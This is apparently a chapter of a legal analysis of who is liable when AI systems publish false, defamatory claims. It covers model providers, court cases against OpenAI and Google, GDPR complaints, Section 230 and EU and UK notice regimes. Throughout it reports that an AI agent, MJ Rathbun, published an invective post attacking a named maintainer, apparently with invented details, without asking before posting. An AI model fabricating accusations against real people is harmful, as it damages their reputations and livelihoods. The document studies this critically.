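An AI company is easy to find and able to pay, but the argument for holding it responsible also rests on its control over the model that writes the content. MJ Rathbun's operator supplied a page of instructions, and a model turned those, along with whatever it found on GitHub, into 1,100 words about Scott Shambaugh. The company that trained the model decides how much effort to put into stopping it from inventing things. It can also correct the model for every customer at once, while an operator can correct only one agent.

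No court appears to have ruled on a claim against a model provider over something an agent published. The rulings so far concern chatbots and search summaries, where a company showed its own system's output to its own users.

### Volokh's argument from notice

In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), the American law professor Eugene Volokh set out the case for liability by applying existing US defamation law to accusations that language models had invented, often with made-up quotations and newspaper articles. His starting example was a man he calls R.R., whom an AI program had linked to a federal prosecution that never took place.

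When the plaintiff has to prove actual malice, an AI company can reply that nobody on its staff knew the statement existed. Volokh accepts this for the period before anyone complains. But if R.R. writes to the company and points out that the quotations don't appear in the publications named, someone there now knows that the program is producing a particular falsehood. *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a draft excerpt on Volokh's blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, compares the company to a reporter who phones the subject of a story, hears that it is wrong, and prints it without checking. *Harte-Hanks* treats that kind of deliberate avoidance as actual malice.

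Volokh calls his remedy "notice-and-blocking". The company would check the complaint, which for an invented quotation means a quick search, and add the false claim to a table. Without any retraining of the model, a filter would compare its output with the table and delete any match before the user saw it. The filter would miss some rewordings and block some innocent sentences. Volokh thinks that is acceptable because the law would require only reasonable steps, and a company that took them would be safe from a claim of knowing falsehood. He would not make companies investigate when a program accurately repeats a credible source's allegation and the subject denies it.

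Volokh argues that a company can communicate a statement even if no employee wrote it. Bookshops don't write the books they sell, he points out, yet they can be liable once they learn that a particular book is defamatory. He also cites the tavern-wall case, *Hellar v. Bianco*. He thinks AI companies have a weaker excuse than a bookshop or a tavern because they made the program that produces the words.

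A private individual would not need the notice theory, since proving negligence is usually enough. For those cases Volokh borrows the test used for defective products, which is whether the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer design. He concedes that lay judges and juries may then have to evaluate complicated claims about which designs are feasible. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* presents what may be the best argument for immunity, that a model's answer is a useful first attempt at research, for the user to take further.

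### Disclaimers and *Walters v. OpenAI*

AI companies' main defence has become that they warn users their models make mistakes. Volokh thinks these warnings should count for little. A user who accepts the terms of service can give up their own rights, but not those of the person the model defames. *Large Libel Models* points out that a newspaper couldn't print that John Smith is a child molester and escape liability by adding that this might be inaccurate. American law also holds people liable for repeating an accusation that they say they don't believe. A label saying that the text is fiction can work, but AI companies don't want to sell their products as fiction.

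The first court to decide a case on the evidence was more receptive to disclaimers. Mark Walters hosts a nationally syndicated radio show about gun rights. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation, though the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Riehl sat on the foundation's board and realised within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented.

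Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* says the court refused to dismiss the case at the outset, without explaining why, and let both sides gather evidence. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI, meaning the undisputed evidence left nothing for a jury to decide. She gave three reasons, each enough to end the case.

The judge held that the output did not state "actual facts" to a reader in Riehl's position. He knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, he had seen repeated warnings, and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data.

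Walters argued that it was negligent to release a product that OpenAI knew would make things up. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake no matter how careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he had none. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, and he did not rebut an expert's testimony that OpenAI led the industry in trying to prevent such errors.

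Walters also could not recover damages. He conceded in his deposition that he had suffered no actual harm, and he had not made the retraction request that Georgia requires for punitive damages.

*Walters* is a poor guide to stronger cases because the only person who read the accusation did not believe it, and the plaintiff brought almost no evidence. Eric Goldman's blog still identifies two awkward implications: if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, this type of lawsuit is pointless, and if courts measure care by industry practice, a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the standard by which they will judge it. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters had compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who begins by saying that the story may not be true. That comparison seems right for an ordinary reader, but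 Riehl was not one. Tedone doubts that courts will keep giving warnings so much weight as people come to rely on AI systems.

### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, an activist known for campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, complains of more serious falsehoods. His Delaware lawsuit identifies 22 outputs from Google's AI tools between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that someone had accused him of raping a minor, that a court had convicted him of violating a restraining order, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Four of the 22 placed him at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. Google does not contend that any of them is true.

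In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Google asked the court to dismiss the case before any evidence was gathered, and Judge Meghan Adams refused on 24 July 2026 (Adams, 2026). She had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations as true and ask only whether he could possibly succeed, which is an easier test to pass than the one in federal court. The ruling shows what a plaintiff can allege and survive a motion to dismiss, but it doesn't establish what Google did.

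Starbuck alleges that false statements about him reached 2,843,917 people, a figure he got from Google's AI. Google objected that he was calling the system a habitual liar and relying on its word in the same complaint. Under the special rules for such a motion, Adams let the number stand because it was at least possible that the system tracked its users and had counted correctly. Outside those rules, the number deserves little weight, because a chatbot ordinarily can't see other users' conversations and can make up a number as easily as it can make up a criminal record. Starbuck also describes two people who asked him about accusations they had seen, and his lawyer accepted that she would eventually have to name them and have them testify.

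Google relied heavily on *Walters*. Adams distinguished it on several grounds:

- The Georgia court ruled after the parties had gathered evidence, including evidence of which warnings Riehl saw. Adams had no such record. She declined to assume what Google's disclaimers said or who had seen them, and left their effect for later.
- Delaware does not require proof that the reader believed the statement.
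- Walters had shown only that OpenAI knew its product could make mistakes in general. Starbuck alleges that he told Google about the problem beforehand and that Google did nothing.

The last of these involves Volokh's notice theory. Starbuck had complained publicly in December 2023 about Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini, and a Google employee exchanged emails with him until she resigned. His lawyers' letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The earliest of the 22 outputs came two days after the second letter.

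Notice to a company does not by itself prove actual malice. The plaintiff has to bring that state of mind "home" to the people responsible for the publication, and can't assemble it from things that different employees knew separately. The same rule protected the *New York Times* in *Sullivan*. The people responsible at a newspaper are usually a reporter and an editor, but with a chatbot it is unclear whether they are the engineers who trained the model, the staff who maintain its filters or the lawyers who open the complaints. Starbuck will have to prove that some of them knew these claims were false and could have stopped them. Adams would not rule out counting the legal department, given how little case law exists and how many people run such a system. She hadn't seen the letters, and nobody outside the case can tell whether they named the accusations that followed.

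Starbuck has another theory of malice. He says the AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but declined to dismiss it. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this attempt to use a chatbot's output to prove its maker's malice. The supposed admission deserves even less trust than the 2.8 million figure, because a model can't reliably explain why its developers trained it as they did, and the right questions can lead it to agree with almost anything. The letters are much better evidence, if their contents match.

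Google assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams took no position on that question. Google made three arguments, about publication, malice and damages, and did not invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck had brought a similar case against Meta and later dropped it.

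### Keene, Wolf River and the other American claims

By June 2026 Volokh had counted nine such claims in US courts. Sergii Grybniak, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, brought the two latest, against Google and X. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes his complaint that AI summaries presented a regulator's fraud allegations, which he had settled without admitting, as a court's finding. He too says that the output continued after he told the companies about it.

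James Keene's case against Google may test the notice theory more cleanly than Starbuck's. Keene went to prison for a drug conspiracy, then helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall. In May 2025, people who searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth" saw an AI Overview (the summary Google places above its search results) stating that Keene was serving life without parole for murdering three women. The system had apparently merged information about Keene and Hall.

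On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let Keene's claim proceed on three of four overviews. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes his reasons for finding *Walters* unhelpful to Google. Riehl had asked a chatbot for AI-generated work and received many signs that it was false, whereas someone who types a name into Google wants facts. A link to an accurate Wikipedia page did not make up for the summary above it, because a reader with no reason to doubt the summary would not click. Durkin, like Adams, left the disclaimer for later, since the parties disputed whether one had appeared.

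Keene is a limited public figure and has to prove actual malice. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes his amended complaint of 14 October 2026, which alleges that he complained three times in mid-2025, that Google apologised privately, and that false overviews still appeared in late September 2026. Some of the later overviews make different claims, such as that he was a "drug-dealing kingpin", and Google wouldn't learn that this was wrong from a complaint about a murder conviction. Another later overview is much more damaging to Google. In June 2025 an overview had stated that Keene was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. He complained, and he says that an overview in June 2026 repeated the statement, which is exactly what Volokh's filter would be meant to block.

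Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has evidence of loss, which Walters lacked. Customers cancelled contracts in late 2024 and told the company they had read on Google that Wolf River had settled with the state attorney general over deceptive sales. No such lawsuit had existed, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Wolf River sued in state court in March 2025 and put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but on 9 January 2026 a federal judge held that it had asked too late, which leaves the case with the Minnesota courts (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). No decision on the merits appears to have followed. The dispute over venue took up most of the case's first year. Wolf River is a business with lawyers and a large claim, but few volunteers in Shambaugh's position could afford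 such litigation.

### The Munich ruling

A German court has gone further than any American one. In January 2026, people who searched for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publishing business, and the German word for "scam" saw AI Overviews that confirmed the suspicion and linked the business to companies running subscription traps. Two publishing companies applied for an injunction. The Regional Court Munich I granted most of it on 28 May 2026 (case 26 O 869/26), with fines of up to €250,000 for each repetition.

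German law treats an ordinary search engine as only indirectly responsible for the pages it lists. It becomes liable once somebody has notified it of an obvious violation, and it has no duty to search for violations itself. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court held Google directly responsible for AI Overviews because Google had made the content its own. According to a detailed account in PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, the written judgment rests on three grounds.

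The first concerns wording. The overviews answered "Yes" to the searcher's suspicion and arranged the material under their own headings, such as typical scams and what to do about them, instead of listing results. The court attributed the text to Google because Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms.

The court gave most weight to fabrication. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the subscription companies. The first source cited in both overviews was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publishers.

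Finally, the court asked whom the publishers could sue if not Google. The owners of the linked websites had never made the false claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations after a complaint, people harmed by less obvious ones would have had no adequate remedy against anyone.

The court rejected Google's argument that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. It said that casual readers may take a self-contained statement at face value, and that a summary would lose most of its usefulness if users had to verify it link by link. It also noted that Google could have compared the overview with its own sources without contacting anyone. The publishers had complained on 2 February by letter, by email and through Google's online form, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar text. Because of those complaints, the court did not have to decide whether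 Google would have been liable without notice.

The German court's treatment of opinion matters for a post like MJ Rathbun's, which is mostly invective. German law protects even unfounded opinions, and the court classed the statement about dubious business practices as an opinion. The statement lost that protection because it rested on an invented connection. The court also gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced it and nobody at Google held it as a conviction. By that reasoning, Rathbun's line "It's insecurity, plain and simple" would carry less weight coming from an agent than from an angry human programmer.

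The ruling is preliminary relief that orders Google to stop but awards no damages, and the publishers lost on two of the statements. Google was contesting it by mid-June, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026) and MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). No appeal court appears to have ruled since. Germany's highest civil court may consider the issue in a related unfair-competition case, in which a court in Hamm allowed an appeal to it. Vetrugno counts the Hamm decision and two from 2025, in Frankfurt and Hamburg, as part of the same trend. The Frankfurt court accepted only that such liability was possible, and the claimant lost because the overview was not false.

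### Complaints under data-protection law

Europeans can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It requires organisations that process personal data to keep it accurate, and gives people the right to have errors corrected or erased. A claim under it does not require proof of malice or damage to reputation.

The Vienna privacy group noyb has filed two data protection complaints against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about him. In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen. ChatGPT had falsely told him that he had murdered two of his sons, mixing this with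 true details such as his home town. The story stopped appearing after OpenAI connected ChatGPT to web search, but noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model and asked the regulator to order a correction and impose a fine.

A complaint is only a request, and noyb's argument has a technical difficulty because a language model consists of billions of numbers, with no entry for Holmen that anyone could look up and amend. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, decided in December 2024 that whether a model contains personal data has to be assessed case by case. The output is easier to classify as personal data, since a sentence accusing a named man of murder is plainly about him. A filter like Volokh's can block that sentence even if nobody can find where in the model it came from.

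The GDPR places responsibility for an agent's post first on the operator. It exempts purely personal activities, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that this exemption does not cover putting other people's details on a public web page. The regulation places the main duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how the data is used. Providers' contracts with business customers usually assign that role to the customer, but a company that runs its own public chatbot can hardly assign it to anyone else.

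### From a company's own answers to an operator's agent

Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* points out that a court has to decide whether the legal publisher of an AI system's words is its owner, its developer or whoever deploys it. OpenAI was all three for ChatGPT, and Google was all three for its overviews, so no judge has yet had to choose. But MJ Rathbun's developers and deployer were different parties.

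The difference disappears when an AI company runs the agent itself. The Hamburg order of 2025 was against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had made a false claim on X about the funding of the campaign group Campact. Grok posts there from its own account, and xAI is both its provider and its operator. The Munich reasoning applies to that arrangement almost unchanged.

The argument from wording is much weaker when an independent operator runs the agent. The model still composed the sentences, but the Munich court also relied on the fact that Google had introduced the system and controlled it alone. Here the provider does not write the soul document, choose the task or decide to publish the result on a blog.

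The strongest argument for this view is based on fabrication. If the agent that accused Shambaugh invented a detail that appears in no source and in none of the operator's instructions, the detail came from the model. A court could confirm this by checking the provider's logs for a false claim that appears in the output but nowhere in the input. The argument works only if the plaintiff can find the right provider and the provider kept the records. It doesn't work for an open-weight model, which the operator can download and run.

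The Munich court's concern about leaving victims without a remedy applies only partly here, because the victim of an agent's post may be able to sue the operator instead of the company. An anonymous operator leaves the victim with the same problem, but the law doesn't usually make the seller of a tool liable because the buyer has hidden. Otherwise, the company's liability would depend on how well its customer hid. The argument is stronger against a company that has made no effort to identify its customers.

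Disclaimers protect a provider less here than in *Walters*, because Riehl had seen the warnings, while the readers of MJ Rathbun's blog had not accepted any terms of service. The terms do help the provider in its dispute with the operator. As the think tank AEI notes, OpenAI's terms require customers to check output for accuracy, and an operator who publishes output without reading it has ignored that requirement. Similarly, the idea that a model's answer is only a first attempt fairly describes what the provider gives the operator, but not what the public reads.

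In American law, a person who publishes a defamatory statement is also responsible for the harm when others repeat it, if the repetition was reasonably to be expected (*Restatement (Second) of Torts*, section 576). The provider could argue that it merely sent text to a customer, who published it, but a company that sells a model for use in agents, and trains it to operate publishing tools, can expect some of its output to end up online. The parties would still dispute whether the provider had published anything in the first place, because no human read the text before it went up.

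Fault still has to be proved, and for that someone in Shambaugh's position would do best with Volokh's defective-design argument, if he is a private individual. *Walters* requires evidence of what a careful company would have done, and competing products could provide it. If one company's model declines to attack a named private person, as Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude would, and another's complies, the plaintiff has a working example of the safer design. In California, AB 316 would also stop the provider from arguing in its defense that the model acted autonomously.

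The provider would reply that reviewers and journalists have good reasons to write harshly about real people, and that a model can't easily tell a fair complaint from an unfair one. This is a strong argument against requiring models to refuse all such writing, but a weaker one against requiring them to ask first. The command to publish is part of the model's output, so a provider could train its model to ask a human for confirmation before it posts an accusation against a named person. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it not to ask, but a provider can make some behaviour hard for customers to switch off. No court has yet accepted this kind of design claim in a defamation case, and a public figure could not use it, because careless design is not actual malice.

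### What notice to a provider could achieve

Volokh's notice theory was designed for falsehoods that a company's system repeats. Keene could complain about an overview in 2025 and show that the same words appeared again in 2026. But an agent usually writes its post once. By the time the subject finds the post, the model has already written it, and the provider can't take the page down. If the provider learned of the post a day later, that wouldn't show actual malice either, because courts generally judge actual malice as of the day the page went up.

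Notifying the provider could still help. If the provider keeps logs, it could search them for the text of the post, find the account that generated it, cut off the customer and preserve the records for a lawsuit. It could also add the false claims to a filter so that its models would not repeat them for any agent. Suppose Shambaugh had written to the right provider on 12 February, and two days later the agent had used the same model to publish the same invented details. The provider would be in much the same position as Keene says Google was. Shambaugh would still have to show that his complaint had reached the people responsible for the model's output.

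None of this helps if the operator switches to another company's model, whose provider has received no complaint. If the operator is running a downloaded model, the developer can't switch it off. The developer could have trained the model more carefully before release, and a negligence claim might cover that decision, but the developer can't respond to a later complaint by changing copies already on other people's computers.

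Notice would be most useful against a different AI company whose search engine or chatbot summarises the agent's post for anyone who looks up its subject. Shambaugh worried about an employer's AI system doing this. The summary would be the company's own output, shown to its own users, as in Munich and in Keene's case, and it could repeat the same accusation for years. Volokh would not expect a company to investigate every disputed allegation from a credible source, but an anonymous bot's blog is hardly a credible source. The person harmed would know which company to write to, and the company could stop repeating the accusation without finding the agent's operator.

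## The view that the host should answer, and what Section 230 protects

Shambaugh did not know who ran MJ Rathbun or which company's model had written the post, and he could not learn either from the operator's anonymous statement about six days later. He did know that the blog was hosted on GitHub Pages. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary with a complaints form and a legal department, could have taken the post down in minutes without identifying the operator.

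The main argument for making hosts answer is that they can remove a post quickly. People attacked by an agent usually want the post gone before an employer reads it, and they want that more than money. A lawsuit against the operator is too slow for this, even if the operator can be found. The host also has the account's sign-up records and can limit how fast any account publishes.

Another argument for host liability is fairness. A host that doesn't know about a post is like a bookshop that hasn't read its stock, but once it receives a detailed complaint, it is choosing to keep the post up, as the tavern owners in *Hellar v. Bianco* chose to leave the remark on their wall. If hosts are never liable, they have little financial reason to read complaints carefully. A reader commenting on Shambaugh's fourth post described deleting a social media page after a stalker set 300 bots on it, and complained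 that websites don't care. Nobody has verified that story, but hosts do have to spend money to remove abusive bots and can often leave them up for free.

### Why liable hosts would delete too much

The main objection is that a host can't tell which complaints are justified. GitHub could have used its own records to check the agent's claim that Shambaugh hid other bots' comments, but it had no way to check whether he felt threatened by the agent's code. It could have asked him, but people deny unflattering stories about themselves whether or not the stories are true.

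A liable host would therefore delete almost anything that drew a complaint, because it gains very little by keeping a stranger's lawful post online and risks damages and legal fees if it guesses wrong. Shambaugh's own posts could be deleted this way. They accuse an operator of running a harmful agent and a news site of printing invented quotations, and anyone who disliked them could complain to his web host. Agents also make complaints easier to produce, since an operator who can automate attacks on someone can also automate demands to remove that person's reply.

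This is a good reason not to make hosts judge disputed facts. It is a much weaker reason to protect a host that keeps a post up after a court has found it false, but American law can protect the host even then.

### How Section 230 works

In 1995 a New York court held in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that an online service could be liable as the publisher of an anonymous user's message, partly because it moderated its message boards. An earlier ruling had treated CompuServe, which did not review its content, more like a bookshop. Services that tried to remove bad material therefore faced a greater risk of liability than services that ignored it. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

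Under Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, courts may not treat anyone who provides or uses an "interactive computer service", which includes websites, as "the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider". That last term means any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A website is therefore protected for what others write, but not for what it writes or helps to write. A second provision protects hosts that remove material in good faith because they consider it objectionable, so GitHub would have faced little legal risk from the operator if it had deleted the blog.

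Complaining to the host doesn't change this. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone posted messages that advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received many angry calls and death threats and complained to AOL repeatedly. He said AOL's records were too poor to identify the poster. A federal appeals court still ruled against him, reasoning that if complaints created liability, services would delete whatever people complained about. Volokh's notice theory would fail against a host for the same reason.

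A person who wins a case against the author may still be unable to make the host remove the content. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a default judgment over Yelp reviews, and the trial court ordered Yelp to remove them. The California Supreme Court set that order aside, with three of its seven justices relying on Section 230. Similarly, a person who found MJ Rathbun's operator and won in court could get an order requiring the operator to delete the post, but might not be able to get one against GitHub.

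Courts still apply Section 230 to newer kinds of host, such as the newsletter platform Substack. A man sued Substack and a journalist over reporting on his arrest. In September 2026, internetcases' *Posts tagged with "Section 230"* reported that Section 230 and the First Amendment protected the publication.

### Who the other provider is when an agent posts

Section 230 protects GitHub only if another "information content provider" provided the post. The agent doesn't qualify, because it is neither a person nor a legal entity. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the post had no such provider and that GitHub isn't protected.

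That argument would probably fail. The definition requires only partial responsibility for creating or developing the information, and the operator asked for a blog, chose its subject and gave the agent an account. The company whose model composed the text may also be partly responsible. GitHub doesn't have to identify which of them was responsible, as long as GitHub wasn't. It would also be odd for a host to lose protection because a person had a program write an attack instead of writing it by hand. No court appears to have decided the question.

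The operator might also invoke Section 230, since it covers users as well as providers. Courts have applied it to people who repost what others wrote. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, includes *Chabot v. Frazier*, a Texas case in which a defendant invoked it over news articles republished on a website. MJ Rathbun's operator and the AI company could each say that the other provided the words. But being responsible "in part" for content is enough to lose protection, so a court could find that both helped develop the post and that neither is protected.

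### When an AI company claims the same protection

An AI company needs a different argument from GitHub's, because its own system produced the words. It has to argue that they came from somebody else, such as the customer who wrote the prompt or the people who wrote the training data. On this view, a model only rearranges other people's text. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* (2026), by a lawyer for Robby Starbuck, rejects that defence. The lawyer has an interest in the outcome, but the argument is sound where a model has invented something. For example, nobody had accused Mark Walters of embezzlement before a model did, so the accusation could not have come from somebody else.

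Section 230 covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which sounds like a chatbot summarising search results. This wording only helps an AI company show that it runs an interactive computer service, and the company must still show that the information came from someone else. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated polemics go beyond digesting content and are not protected, though the Court did not rule on that.

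AI companies have been reluctant to raise Section 230 as a defence. Google's motion in *Starbuck* did not mention it, and Fortune (2025) quotes an observer who pointed out that Character.AI, a chatbot company, had not raised it in a case against it either. He took this as a sign that such companies doubt the defence would work. They may also be avoiding it because it is awkward to argue both that a chatbot's words are the company's own constitutionally protected speech and that somebody else provided them.

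### *Bouck v. Meta*

Meta raised Section 230 in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, a case about AI-written ads. The plaintiffs had bought shares in China Liberal Education Holdings, a Chinese penny stock, after clicking on investment ads on Facebook and Instagram. The ads led to WhatsApp groups where scammers promoted the shares, which became nearly worthless. At least 86 versions of the ads featured Savita Subramanian, a well-known Bank of America analyst who had nothing to do with them.

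The scammers had allegedly used Meta's advertising tools, including Advantage+ Creative, which generates new text and images from an advertiser's message. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in Northern California rejected Meta's defence at that stage in a ruling of 24 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints long passages of the ruling. Seeborg cited an experiment by a Reuters journalist who had asked the tool for an ad about 10% weekly returns. Some results repeated that phrase, but others added sales lines the journalist had not typed, such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Seeborg accepted that the tool needed a scammer's idea, but wrote that the "language is still the creation of Meta".

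On the same day, Seeborg ruled the other way in a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*. Two financial advisers complained that scammers had used their likenesses in similar ads and that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. Seeborg held that Section 230 protected Meta because the scammers alone had made the content. Under the two rulings, Section 230 protects a platform that distributes someone else's lie but not one that writes part of it.

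Seeborg dismissed the *Bouck* case on 11 June because a federal statute bars most such securities claims under state law, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog. The plaintiffs' argument that Meta had written some of the false statements got them past Section 230 but brought their claims under the securities statute. Another judge dismissed two similar cases on the same ground in July. The *Suddeth* plaintiffs amended their complaint, and Meta again invoked Section 230, according to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026).

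The March ruling also has limits as a precedent. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that Seeborg had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and that his decision doesn't bind other courts. Still, his reasoning is bad for a provider whose model invents facts for an agent. In *Bouck*, the scammers supplied the basic lie and Meta's tool embellished it. MJ Rathbun's operator, by their own account, supplied no claims about Shambaugh, so any invented detail came from the model. A provider would have a better defence if an operator typed in a false accusation and asked the model only to correct the spelling.

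Seeborg also rejected Meta's claim that it didn't know what the ads said because software had reviewed them. Meta had chosen to use software, he wrote, so it could not plead ignorance. He was discussing whether Meta had knowingly helped a fraud, not actual malice in a defamation case. But a plaintiff suing an operator who never reads their agent's posts would want to cite his reasoning.

### Hosts that run their own AI

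A host can lose its protection by adding AI of its own. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, distinguishes between uses of AI. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a court held that using AI to moderate posts did not remove a site's protection. A site that uses AI to summarise users' reviews may be publishing something new. Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects recommendations. The court in *Suddeth* held that it does, but in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) another federal appeals court held that it did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous challenge to a child.

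GitHub only stored MJ Rathbun's post and delivered it to visitors, which is the clearest case for protection. But GitHub also sells its own coding agent, Copilot. If Copilot had invented an accusation and published it on GitHub, the company would have been both the host and the model's supplier, and could not have said that the words came entirely from someone else. X is already in that position with Grok. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) considers what happens when X spreads a fake video and users then ask Grok, on X, whether it is real. X's claim to protection is strong for the video but weak for Grok's answer. A proposed class action over sexualised images made by Grok might test this, but KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that in August 2026 the parties were still disputing whether to move the case from California to Texas.

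### Attempts to narrow Section 230

Much of Section 230's value to hosts comes from ending lawsuits early, before they become expensive. On 10 August 2026 a federal appeals court made that harder in a case that California and others had brought against Meta. *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026) held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued. A host that loses on Section 230 at the start of a case therefore generally has to wait until the case ends to appeal. The ruling applies to federal courts in California, where GitHub is based.

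EFF, a digital civil liberties group, argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that smaller services will now delete users' posts to avoid the expense of litigation. Techdirt makes much the same complaint in the title of *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026). They are right that this cost can silence people even when the law is on their side. But trial judges can still dismiss a case at the outset, and one probably would dismiss a case over a post that GitHub had no part in writing.

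Several members of Congress want to go further. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act*, which would have removed Section 230 protection against claims based on generative AI, according to the Benton Institute's *Sens. Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*. The bill did not pass. It covered a service's own use or supply of generative AI, so it would have exposed the company behind MJ Rathbun's model to such claims, but probably not GitHub.

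More recent proposals would repeal Section 230. Ten senators from both parties sponsored the U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which went to a committee that December. One of them, Lindsey Graham, said in a statement from Senator Durbin's office (2025) that people harmed by social media companies should "have their day in court". A House bill would end the law on 31 December 2026, but the Free Speech Coalition's *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* page lists it as only introduced. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill of March 2026 would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. None of these appears to have become law. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that in November senators still hoped to pass online-safety measures as part of the annual defence bill.

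Full repeal would help someone in Shambaugh's position, but it would also help anyone who wanted his posts taken down. Courts would presumably return to the older rules, under which a distributor can be liable once it knows something is defamatory. Hosts would then have a reason to delete posts before checking whether a complaint is valid, as the court in *Zeran* described.

### Notice systems in the EU and the UK

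The law can require hosts to respond to complaints without treating them as the author. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. This approach suits images better than accusations, because the platform doesn't have to work out whether a story is true before removing an image.

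The EU's Digital Services Act covers all illegal content, as defined by national law. A host is not liable for what a user stores with it if it doesn't know the material is illegal and acts quickly once it finds out. It has no general duty to monitor its users. A person who complains must explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, normally supply a name and email address, and state that the complaint is made in good faith. The host is treated as knowing about the content from the complaint only if a careful host could see that it was illegal without a detailed legal examination. The host must tell the complainant what it decided, and must generally give the user reasons for any removal.

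A European maintainer in Shambaugh's position could use this procedure, but much of MJ Rathbun's post would probably stay online. "It's insecurity, plain and simple" is an opinion, and no careful host could call it obviously illegal. An invented criminal conviction would be easier to get removed, especially if the complainant attached an official certificate showing no convictions. The system also protects hosts only for content that users provide, which is consistent with the Munich ruling against Google over text its own AI had written.

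European privacy law can require more of a host. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, an unknown person posted an advertisement falsely offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The website removed it within an hour of her complaint, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the website was responsible for the personal data. The court said the website should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data before publication and checked who was placing them. The ruling concerned an online marketplace and data about a person's sex life. It would be hard to apply to a blog post about code reviews, but easier to apply if an agent published someone's medical records.

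The United Kingdom's solution is the most relevant to anonymous agents. Under section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013, a website operator (here meaning the host) has a defence if it did not post the statement itself. The claimant can defeat the defence by showing that they couldn't identify the poster well enough to sue, that they sent the host a proper complaint, and that the host failed to follow the required procedure. Regulations set out the steps:

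1. The complainant tells the host where the statement is, why it is defamatory, and what is untrue or unsupported in it. They also confirm that they don't know enough about the poster to sue.
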